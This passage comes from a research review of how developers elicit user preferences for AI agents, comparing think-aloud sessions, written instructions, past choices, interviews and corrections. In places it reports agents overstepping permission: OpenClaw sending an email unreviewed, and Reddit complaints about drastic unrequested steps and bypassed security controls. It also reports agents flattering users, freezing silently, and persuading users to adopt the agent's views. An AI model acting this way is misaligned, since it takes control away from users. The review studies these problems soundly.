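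Participants consistently wanted to approve irreversible steps, such as a purchase they couldn't cancel. They disagreed about most other things, including whether the agent should show a plan before starting and whether it should guess when a request was ambiguous. But they generally agreed that they would be unlikely to watch the agent closely in real life, because an agent they had to watch would save them little time. Several pointed out that an interrupt button doesn't help someone who isn't looking. Think-aloud sessions keep participants watching the agent, so they are a poor test of the controls people would need when using it unattended.

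Before the sessions, Cheng and colleagues drew up a list of 21 aspects of agent design. They sorted 612 remarks into these categories and didn't need a new one. This only modestly supports the list, because they had chosen the tasks to cover situations on it. A second researcher, who could see the first researcher's labels, checked 103 of the remarks and would have labelled 19 differently.

### People using real agents

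Shome and colleagues gave their 31 participants real agents, Operator and Manus. Each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers picked tasks that people would care about, and asked for slides that participants would be willing to present themselves. They told participants to use the agent however felt natural. None of the participants had used an agent before, though most used chatbots often.

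Many participants didn't know what the agents could do or how much to tell them. One asked for slides about bats and got many photographs with hardly any text, as if the speaker were already an expert. Another complained that the agent had planned a trip without asking whether he wanted one bed or two. Operator repeatedly asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides. One participant said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," because she thought it was asking her to make the slides herself.

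Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without a message, and many users didn't realise that anything had failed. Some blamed the website or their own security settings, and one blamed his own ignorance of the product. Thinking aloud revealed that users sometimes blamed themselves, which a log could not have shown even if it recorded that the agent had stopped.

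Participants nevertheless rated the agents highly. Average scores on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, ranged from about 70 to 91 across the combinations of agent and task. Shome and colleagues think novelty may partly explain the high ratings. The higher-rated agent also changed with the task. Operator led by 11 points on the holiday task and Manus led by 21 points on the slides task, though each average came from only 9 to 13 people. A developer who tested one task and one agent could easily have misjudged which product people preferred.

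### Mistakes and overstepped permission

Users' complaints that an agent did the job badly tend to be mixed with complaints that it did something they had not allowed. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tried to separate the two. Twenty computer science students spent about 45 minutes using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each of five tasks, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 and wrote about the most confusing or risky part, but they didn't think aloud.

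| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to the student, and all 20 students brought this up, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this pattern "delegation regret", meaning that users accept the quality of the work but regret that the agent acted without their approval. A milder form appeared when the agent saved a schedule to a student's folder without mentioning it, which surprised eight of the 20.

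The students had told the agent to send the email because that was the task. One of them admitted this but said the agent should still have stopped for a review. The complaint is therefore more about "write and send" leaving unclear whether the user gets to review the email first than about the agent ignoring a limit. A traveller who types "book the cheapest flight" may also feel, when the confirmation arrives, that the agent should have checked with them before booking.

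The effect may be less clear than it looks, for several reasons. The email also got the lowest score for success, so some of the lost trust could be a reaction to the quality of the work. Participants were asked for the riskiest part of each task, so it is less surprising that they all worried about an unreviewed email. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and only one task involved contacting another person. Pochampally and colleagues suspect that people object when an action is both irreversible and visible to others, but they accept that their design can't separate these factors from other differences between the tasks. The assignment check had higher stakes and caused no such reaction, but in that task the agent only gave advice and left the final decision to the student.

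*Babysitting AI Agents* examined a much larger set of complaints, drawn from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of the posts. Of these failures, 29 percent involved running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping too soon, 27 percent involved ignoring instructions or departing from the expected plan, and about 14 percent involved overstepping permission, for example by doing unrequested work or taking a drastic step without asking.

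These figures don't show whether users mind mistakes or overstepping more. The researchers left out complaints that an agent wasn't capable of the task, so they didn't count many ordinary mistakes. The categories also overlap. For example, an agent that ignores "don't touch the other files" has both disobeyed an instruction and exceeded its permission.

In July and August 2026, the same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, who read short scenarios and rated how serious each failure was. Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5, while asking for permission unnecessarily scored 1.93. The failures users rated most serious were generally those they expected to be hardest to notice, including several forms of overstepping.

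The student ratings, the survey and the Apple sessions have different weaknesses, so their agreement about asking first is stronger evidence than any one of them. But a participant who rates a single unnecessary question as trivial might mind the fortieth in a week, so developers can't learn from these studies how many confirmations a user would tolerate.

### What ten or thirty people can show

A small study can be good at finding problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, and participants are independent, the chance that at least one of n participants will run into it is

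chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a quarter of travellers would miss an overnight layover in an agent's summary. Ten sessions then have a 94 percent chance of including at least one traveller who misses it. If only one traveller in twenty would miss it, the chance falls to 40 percent, and it takes 31 sessions to reach 80 percent. A small study that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that rare problems don't exist.

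Estimating how common a problem is takes far more people than finding it. If five of 20 participants miss the layover, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all travellers who would miss it is about 11 to 47 percent. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take nearly 300 people. These figures also assume that participants are a random sample of travellers, which Apple employees and computer science undergraduates are not. The share who complain also depends on how often the researchers arrange for something to go wrong.

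Shome and colleagues defend their sample size by citing research in which interviews commonly stopped producing new themes after 12 to 24 people. That is a reasonable standard for listing problems, but meeting it does not show which problems affect most users or which would make someone stop using the agent.

Open questions are a poor way to count problems even with more people. At the start of the *Babysitting AI Agents* survey, participants described a failure they remembered. Only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that counted as a failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types in the researchers' list. After participants read the scenarios, every type was recognised by at least one person. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The number of people who had experienced a type of failure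 had almost no correlation with how often participants recalled it (−0.06) or with the number of Reddit complaints about it (0.03).

A single session in which a user mistakes a frozen agent for their own error shows how that misunderstanding can arise. To find out whether a clearer message would prevent it, researchers would need to show the message to some users and not others.

None of the five studies measured participants' satisfaction later, so they cannot show whether people's remarks predict it. Twenty people would also be too few to tell. If their remarks had a correlation of 0.4 with their satisfaction a month later, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.72, so the remarks might predict satisfaction well or not at all.

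| Study | Finds problems | Explains them | Estimates how common they are | Predicts satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Yes, but only among six chosen failures | Partly, from imagined reactions | No | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes, in staged situations | Partly, but not for faults of real models | No | No |
| Shome and colleagues | Yes | Yes, where users reveal a misunderstanding | No | No |
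| Pochampally and colleagues | Yes | Partly, because tasks differed in several ways | No | No |
| *Babysitting AI Agents* | Yes, mostly in coding | Partly, from users' own accounts | Roughly, for experienced users | No |

The survey's estimates are rough because each participant rated only five types of failure, which left 14 to 17 ratings for each type. For example, 15 of 17 people (88 percent) had seen an agent give in to them against the evidence, but the interval around that figure runs from 66 to 97 percent.

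### After the first session

These sessions mostly record first encounters, and larger samples would not change that. Some of Shome and colleagues' participants gave the agent one small step at a time and found that it treated the step as the whole task. Others thought their first message had to be perfect. One first assumed that he had to supply the material for his slides, then discovered that the agent would do the research. A specification based on his early remarks would have reflected a belief that he gave up within twenty minutes.

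People may also want more or less control over agents as they gain experience with them. One of the Apple participants predicted that people would let an agent pay for a pizza without hesitation once it had worked a few times. In the *Babysitting AI Agents* survey, people who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who had only imagined it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again.

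The survey asked everyone only once, so it cannot show whether people get used to failures. Users who gave up on agents after a bad failure would not have been in a sample of frequent users, and people who had experienced a failure may have been thinking of a mild one. Some had become more careful while staying willing to delegate. One participant undid all of an agent's changes, redid the work without it, and now checks every change before accepting it, but called the failure only slightly serious. Similarly, according to Digital Watch's account of Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted more often, so it would be inaccurate to say that they simply wanted less control.

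Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoubleAgents*, observed ten people over two days as they used an agent to organise a series of university talks. Language models played the invited speakers, so a day of waiting for replies took a minute or two. Participants approved plans, edited emails and answered the agent's questions, and the system turned their decisions into rules. For example, if a participant agreed to let a speaker appear by video, the agent could approve the next such request without asking. Participants became more comfortable handing over work and relied on the agent more, but they still wanted control when something unusual came up or the right action depended on context.

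The agent was learning the participants' preferences during those two days, so they may have been responding to a better agent as well as getting used to it. Either way, the result suggests that a user's first answer about control shouldn't be treated as permanent. For example, a traveller who wants to approve every hotel in March may by June want to hear only about the ones that can't be cancelled.

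Session length is also a problem. Twenty minutes is enough to see an agent freeze, but not to find out what happens when it works unattended for an afternoon, or whether the user still reads its summaries after a month. The Apple sessions in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2025) lasted 90 minutes but covered a series of small tasks. Short sessions are likely to miss the problems that are becoming more common. On Reddit, the share of complaints about agents that waste resources or don't know when to stop rose between January 2025 and June 2026, while the share about ignored instructions and plans fell from 31 to 21 percent. *Babysitting AI Agents* suggests that people may be delegating larger tasks as models get better at following instructions.

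Studies that follow people for weeks seem to be rare. In *Are We There Yet?* (2026), eight blind people who use screen readers kept a diary for three weeks while using a working agent on their computers. They recorded commands, breakdowns and reflections soon after each event, which left less time for forgetting and hindsight than an interview at the end would have. But the researchers wanted to learn how blind users word their commands and how failures unfold, not whether each person came to want more or less control over the three weeks. Pochampally and colleagues call for longer studies to answer that question, as do Wheeler and colleagues, whose survey used hypothetical tasks.

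### Whether the recommendations work

None of the five studies tested its design recommendations on new users. Shome and colleagues propose six, including plans that users can edit before the agent starts and a way to return to an earlier step. Pochampally and colleagues sketch an interface that marks irreversible actions and asks for permission, and say that it still needs testing. Cheng and colleagues decline to recommend particular designs because the field is too young, and suggest controlled experiments instead. Liang, Barik and colleagues turned the Apple list into a tool for building trial versions of agents, and 14 new participants tried it. This trial tested whether the tool helps people design agents, but not whether users prefer the resulting agents.

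The closest thing to a full test of these methods is the oversight study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Its final interface drew on comments from two earlier groups of users and was tested with twelve new people. The interface made them faster and more confident, but no better at catching wrong answers.

The request for a last look before an irreversible step could fail in the same way. To test this, a developer could randomly assign new users to an agent that shows each booking before paying or one that pays straight away, with free cancellation for both groups. After two months, the developer could compare how many bookings each group cancelled and how satisfied people were with their trips. The developer could also put an obvious mistake, such as the wrong month, in a preview near the end of the two months to see whether users were still reading.

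## Which elicitation methods predict what users will accept

Watching people use agents reveals many complaints, but it doesn't show whether a specification based on them would improve the agent. To find that out, a developer has to compare methods, such as interviewing travellers, asking them for written instructions and having them choose between sample itineraries. The same travellers should go through all three, because some people are easier to predict than others. Each method should produce its own specification, and the same agent should then use each one to predict the travellers' choices between new itineraries.

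The comparison also needs a baseline, which is an agent that knows nothing about the traveller. Most people prefer a short layover to a long one at the same price, so an agent that assumes this will often be right. If it predicts 80 percent of choices without any information and 82 percent after an hour-long interview, the interview has added only two points:

gain = match rate with the specification − match rate with no information about the user

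Here the match rate is the share of new choices that the agent predicts correctly.

Testing every method on the same people can let earlier methods affect the results of later ones. A traveller who has just compared twenty itineraries, for example, will probably write better instructions than one who hasn't. A developer can randomize the order of the methods, or test each method on a different group, which requires more people.

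### Past choices against written instructions

The experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) comes close to this design. It used lotteries instead of flights because a few amounts and probabilities describe a lottery completely.

The 267 participants, all US adults, first chose between 13 pairs of lotteries. They then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent, with their earlier choices on the screen, and decided whether an agent should act on their choices or on their instructions. Finally, they chose between 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these answers to score the agents. Their bonus came from one lottery that either they or one of the agents had picked, which gave them a reason to choose honestly and write useful instructions. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

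| What the agent received | New choices matched | Gain over nothing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% | – |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% | 3 |
| The person's written instructions | 71% | 6 |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% | 8 |
| All 13 choices | 74% | 9 |

The three-point difference between choices and instructions was statistically reliable, but it amounts to one extra correct prediction in about 33. Neither method came close to predicting every choice. The uninformed agent got 35 percent of choices wrong, and seeing 13 of a person's choices removed only about a quarter of those errors. A standard economic formula fitted to the same choices predicted 75 percent correctly, so the agent was probably making reasonable use of them. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, since people don't always make the same choice twice. Ellis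 and Huang did not repeat any pair exactly, so it is hard to say how high the match rate could go.

Compared with past choices, instructions did worst on easy decisions, where mistakes may matter most. In two of the 13 new pairs, one lottery was clearly better or had a much higher average payout. The agent with instructions mispredicted 5 percent of these choices, and the agent with past choices mispredicted 1 percent. A traveller can probably forgive an agent for misjudging two similar flights more readily than for booking an obviously bad one.

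Two of the 13 choices were enough for the agent to equal the instructions, if they came from the hard pairs or from pairs designed to catch people being inconsistent. Two choices from easy pairs were less useful, presumably because nearly everyone answers those the same way. Similarly, a developer would learn little by asking whether a traveller prefers a two-hour layover to a fourteen-hour one at the same fare, and more by asking whether the shorter layover is worth another $150.

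One feature of the design favored past choices, and another favored written instructions. The new pairs closely resembled the old ones, and some were old pairs with the prizes multiplied by ten, so an agent with the past choices had often seen the answer to a very similar question. Its advantage might be smaller if it knew how someone chooses flights and had to pick a hotel. But participants wrote their instructions while looking at 13 of their own choices, and users who have to write instructions from scratch would probably do worse.

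### Why the instructions fell short

The instructions that Claude wrote from people's choices reached 73 percent, reliably better than people's own instructions and statistically indistinguishable from the choices themselves. Written instructions can therefore capture most of what the choices reveal, but people left some of it out. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, or about 40 words, while Claude's averaged 1,546 characters. People also used the words "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude did, and "expected" and "value" far less often.

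This remedy depends on the model. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model reached only 71 percent using instructions it had written itself. It reached 74 percent using Claude's instructions, so the weakness was in how GPT-5.4 wrote instructions.

Choices helped most with people whose answers were inconsistent. Someone might take a sure prize over an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but then prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. Both chances have been divided by four, which shouldn't change the preference under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For people with no such reversals, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each reversal, up to four, was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for instructions and 2.6 points lower for choices. Ellis and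 Huang suggest that people with reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Some may have been careless, since a person who clicks at random will produce reversals and may also write poor instructions.

The agent based on choices predicted new choices better for 46 percent of participants, and the agent based on instructions did so for 28 percent, while the rest tied. People did not reliably know which agent worked better for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent had delegated to the better agent, which is not reliably above the 50 percent expected from guessing (p = 0.133). Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistakes came from their expectations. However, each person made only 13 new choices, so one choice changes the match rate by almost eight percentage points. Luck must have decided which agent scored better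 for many people, and even someone who knew which agent suited them would sometimes have seemed to pick the wrong one.

Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both the choices and the instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent of the time. A traveller whose instructions conflict with their past choices could therefore get different flights depending on which model runs the agent.

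Lotteries are much simpler than most of what people delegate, because they have no photographs to like or dislike and their descriptions are complete. The researchers also did not ask whether people were satisfied with the lotteries the agents picked. A match rate counts every wrong prediction equally, although a traveller may be content with a flight that was a close second choice. People can also regret what they chose, as buyers in the RLHS shopping experiment did once they learned what they had bought.

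### Skill at instructing an agent

Written instructions also depend on how well someone writes for an AI system. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) gave everyone the same goal, so that differences in taste could not explain differences in results. Participants wrote instructions for two agents, one buying and one selling a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents were bargaining over the $4,000 in between. Participants earned more when their agents got better deals. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

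Only the instructions and the model's randomness could make one participant's results differ from another's. The results varied widely, at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Differences in the text of the instructions accounted for about 63 percent of the variation. Participants' measured characteristics, including demographics and personality, accounted for about 17 percent, although the agents had no information about these. Switching to a better model made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct agents well "machine fluency".

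This experiment doesn't measure how well people describe their preferences, because a participant could have stated the goal perfectly and still lost money through a poor bargaining strategy. It does suggest that a match rate for written instructions is an average over people who are good and bad at writing them. A developer who tests instructions on colleagues, who write them all day, will probably overestimate how well written instructions work for everyone else.

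### Questions from a language model

An agent can do some of the elicitation itself by asking users questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* using GPT-4, a model now long out of date. They recruited 388 people for three tasks: saying which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid.

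Each person used one method for up to five minutes. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions. Others answered open questions from GPT-4, answered its yes-or-no questions, or judged examples it invented. For the articles, two more groups labelled real examples. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the record of each session to predict their answers. The researchers measured how much more probability GPT-4 assigned to a person's actual answer than it had before the session. They also considered how quickly each method improved the predictions.

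Questions improved on the baseline in all three tasks, but for email addresses only the invented examples gave a statistically significant gain. By the end of the session, the questioning methods outperformed written instructions in six of ten comparisons, and yes-or-no questions did so in every setting. People generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing instructions, and often less so.

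For email addresses, written instructions made predictions slightly worse than no information. This could be noise, but some people had asked for things they didn't want. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", presumably because they hadn't thought of universities when writing the rule. Asking about a specific ".edu" address would have revealed this before the agent rejected anyone's address.

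Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. People who had answered the questions gave much the same answers to the new cases as people who had written instructions. That is reassuring, but with only 20 to 30 people for each method in each task, a modest change would have been hard to detect. Writing instructions may also change preferences, and everyone in this check had either answered questions or written instructions.

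The size of the gain today is hard to estimate, because a current model would probably ask better questions but would also guess better without asking any. Each method had its own group of participants, which prevents one method from affecting the next but makes small differences between methods less certain.

### Pairs, corrections and edits

Comparing options seems to demand less of people than scoring them one by one. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested scoring single options, comparing two, and ranking several at once, using texts and images. People went through more rounds when they scored options than when they compared or ranked them. Ranking a longer list took more time, but no more per item than comparing two options. People were more likely to give incomplete answers when they had to rank a list and couldn't mark two options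 as equal. A traveller choosing between itineraries should therefore have a "no preference" button.

A choice between two itineraries still doesn't reveal which difference mattered. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tried showing people what a model had inferred from their choices and letting them correct it. In one experiment, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical, and in another, 449 people picked films to watch. Each person made 20 choices. A third of the participants only made choices. The others also saw three inferences with each choice, such as that they liked emotional films. One group kept or removed each inference, and the other moved it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

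The researchers then tested the model's predictions on held-out choices. For the dilemmas, keeping or removing inferences raised accuracy by 4.5 points over choices alone, and using the scale raised it by 2.3. For films, the scale added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences made no statistically significant difference (−0.7). Corrections helped less as the model was fitted to more choices, so they would suit an agent with few choices to learn from, such as an AI travel agent whose user books twice a year.

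A change to the model that required nothing from users helped more. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model list ten things people might care about in each domain, such as humour or suspense in films. Restricting the model to these ten dimensions, instead of ten random ones, raised accuracy by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. In the PRISM ratings, too, a better general model improved predictions more than any information about the individual did.

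All 20 choices came from a single session, so people who had just confirmed that they liked emotional films may then have chosen films that fitted that description.

Users can also correct an agent's work directly, for example by editing an email it drafted. A developer can treat the edited email as an example of what the user wants, or assume only that the user prefers it to the original. The second assumption is safer because, according to *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), users may fix only part of a response and leave it far from ideal.

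Many users leave AI drafts unchanged. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes experiments in which writers had to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Their edits were much rarer and smaller than the researchers had expected. An untouched draft could mean that the writer agreed with it, or only that it seemed good enough to leave alone. The second explanation is more likely for less skilled users, since *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that they tend to go along with an AI system's output, while skilled users keep refining it until they get what they need. An agent that learns from edits may therefore serve skilled users best.

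A demonstration avoids part of this problem because the user does the whole task. The traveller could book one trip while the agent records each search and click. None of these experiments compared a recorded demonstration with instructions or questions, so it isn't clear whether the extra effort would be worthwhile.

### Approving one's own specification

The easiest way to check a specification is to show it to the user and ask if it is right. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) shows that the user's answer can be misleading. Twelve people in the United Kingdom helped design agents to represent their preferences about home energy use. Each person filled in a long survey, and an AI model turned the answers into a description of that person. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered three test questions about energy, and compared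 their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, the model revised the description and the agent answered again.

Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Ten of the twelve people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat and one strongly disagreed. But the agents' answers to the new scenarios ranged from almost complete agreement with their owners to almost complete disagreement. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on this, the agent was in favour and the person against. The people worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents wrote about the needs of the electricity grid.

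The agents were also much more alike than the people were. They never chose a neutral answer, although people sometimes did, and they tended to cite values such as choice and transparency where people mentioned a sick child or a television programme. Agents did best on questions that most people answered the same way, where a personal description was least needed. Each participant saw only one agent, so none of them could have noticed this pattern.

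Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants judged their agents mainly on the test questions from the interview, which the researcher had already used to improve the agents, so their ratings show little about how well the agents would answer new questions. People also tend to recognise themselves in flattering, general descriptions (the Barnum effect) and to value things they helped to make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. In those cases the agent persuaded them, so their agreement is weak evidence that it had understood them beforehand.

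The study, whose title includes the word "may", doesn't establish that taking part causes overtrust, because it had only twelve participants and no group who received a finished agent without helping to design it. People may also not have had settled views on such unfamiliar questions, so some of the disagreement could come from people changing their minds between sessions. Fell also didn't test an agent with no description, so it is unclear how much an hour of interviewing improved the predictions.

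In the film experiment, which had much larger groups, people who had kept or removed inferences also clearly preferred the resulting profile to one based on their choices alone, even though the corrections had not improved its predictions. They may have liked it because it repeated what they had just told the model.

A developer can make approval more informative by adding a comparison. The traveller could rate two specifications, their own and one written for a different traveller, without knowing which is which. If they rate the other traveller's almost as highly, their approval of their own is weak evidence that it fits them. Better still, the developer could show them what an agent would book under each specification for five trips the interview didn't cover.

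### Satisfaction with an agent's deals

For one week, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents trade real possessions on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. An AI interviewer spent less than ten minutes asking each person what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how the agent should negotiate. The agents then traded without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people were broadly satisfied. In a survey afterwards, 46 percent of respondents said they would pay for such a service.

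This comes closer than the lotteries to measuring whether people accept what a delegated agent does, but it can't show whether the interviews helped, because every participant had one and there was no comparison group whose agents had less information. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent evidently had some information about his taste, but the interview had not covered what he already owned. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, each given $100 to spend.

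Anthropic also ran simulated versions of the market in which some people had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Satisfaction hardly differed between the two models. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. People who see only their own deals have little to compare them with, so satisfaction scores may also differ little between good and mediocre specifications.

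The negotiation style people asked for also had no clear effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the difference that remained after accounting for that was not statistically significant. In the used-car experiment, by contrast, instructions explained most of the variation. The car negotiations had a fixed sum to divide and a bonus for winning it, while colleagues selling ping-pong balls to one another had less reason to bargain hard.

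People may also prefer something that helps them less. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) argues this about AI-written plans, based on a study in which users compared pairs of plans and then carried one out. Comparing the plans first had no clear effect on how accurately or quickly people finished, which suggests that asking for preferences this way did little harm. But a developer who wants an agent to help users get things done should also measure whether users succeed.

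### Think-aloud and new choices

Researchers have tested whether thinking aloud helps to predict choices, but mostly when people choose for themselves. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, recorded 72 students talking through 19 choices between lotteries. GPT-4 predicted 83 percent of the choices from the transcripts and 51 percent from the lotteries alone. However, the students made each remark just before the choice it helped to predict, and a remark such as "I'll take the second one" more or less states the choice. An agent needs to predict what a person will choose next month, when they aren't there to think aloud.

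*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. A language model wrote small programs to describe how each of 72 people chose between lotteries, using either their choices alone or their choices plus transcripts of them thinking aloud. The researchers then tested the programs on ten other choices by the same person. Adding the transcripts improved the fit for 60 percent of people, and the average improvement was statistically reliable.

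The study reports a statistical measure of fit, so it doesn't show how many more choices the transcripts helped to predict. The language model tried many programs for each person and kept the ones that best fitted the ten test choices, so those choices were not entirely new. Both conditions had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer than the absolute scores. Participants also thought aloud before every choice, including the ten in the test. Russo and colleagues found that speaking can change how people choose between gambles, so a specification from a think-aloud session might predict a silent user's choices less well.

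People's spoken reasons may also be less personal than they sound. *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026) found that people's reasons for choosing between lotteries varied more with the lotteries than with the person. If the same is true of choosing flights, "fourteen hours is too long" mostly describes the flight. A developer who collects such remarks could learn a good deal about what travellers generally dislike, but less about how they differ from one another.

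None of these experiments gave a think-aloud transcript to an agent that then acted for the speaker. A developer could test this by randomly assigning travellers to choose between ten pairs of itineraries, either while thinking aloud or in silence, and writing a specification from each session. For the people who thought aloud, the developer would write a second specification from their choices alone. A month later, everyone would choose between new itineraries in silence. The developer could then compare how well the two specifications predicted the think-aloud group's new choices to see what the words added, and use the silent group to check whether thinking aloud had changed people's preferences or made them harder to predict.

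The evidence on critique is only slightly better. In PRISM, written comments on earlier conversations barely improved predictions of people's ratings. In ThoughtTrace, private notes helped a model predict a user's next message, but that doesn't show that such notes predict later choices.

The gains in the table below are not comparable from row to row, because the tasks, models and baselines differ.

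| Method | What the researchers predicted | Size of gain | Cost to the user | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choices (Ellis and Huang) | New choices between lotteries | 9 points over no information | 13 choices; two hard ones equalled written instructions | New lotteries closely resembled the old ones |
| Written instructions (Ellis and Huang) | The same | 6 points over no information | At least a minute of writing, after 13 choices | Depends on skill at instructing agents |
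| Instructions an AI wrote from choices (Ellis and Huang) | The same | 8 points over no information | 13 choices and no writing | Worked with Claude's instructions but not GPT-5.4's |
| Questions from a model (Li and colleagues) | Views on articles, stealing bread and email addresses | Better than no information in all three tasks | Up to five minutes; often less effort than writing | Old model; different people for each method |
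| Choices plus corrected inferences (Wojtowicz and colleagues) | Other choices from the same session | 2.3 to 4.5 points over choices alone for dilemmas; −0.7 to 2.6 for films | 20 choices, with three inferences to check each time | People liked some profiles that predicted no better |
| Edits to an agent's work | Not compared with the other methods | Unknown | Little, if the user is already reviewing the work | Many people edit little or nothing |
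| Demonstration | Not compared with the other methods | Unknown | Doing the whole task once | May not cover new situations |
| Co-designed description (Fell) | Answers to new questions about home energy | Not measured against a baseline | A long survey and an hour's interview | Approval was much higher than accuracy |
| Short interview (Anthropic) | Nothing directly; people rated real and simulated deals | Not measured against a baseline | Less than ten minutes | Ratings barely distinguished strong agents from weak ones |
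| Written critique (PRISM comments) | Which chatbot answers people rated higher | 0.13 points over a general model | A comment after a conversation | The gain could be chance |
| Think-aloud added to choices (Xie and colleagues) | Other lottery choices from the same session | Better fit for 60% of people; gain in accuracy unknown | Talking through every choice | **Not tested with a delegated agent** |
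| Think-aloud alone, concurrent or retrospective | **Not tested on later choices or on satisfaction with an agent** | Unknown | A session of up to an hour, plus an analyst's time | Speaking may change the preference, and hindsight may colour a later report |
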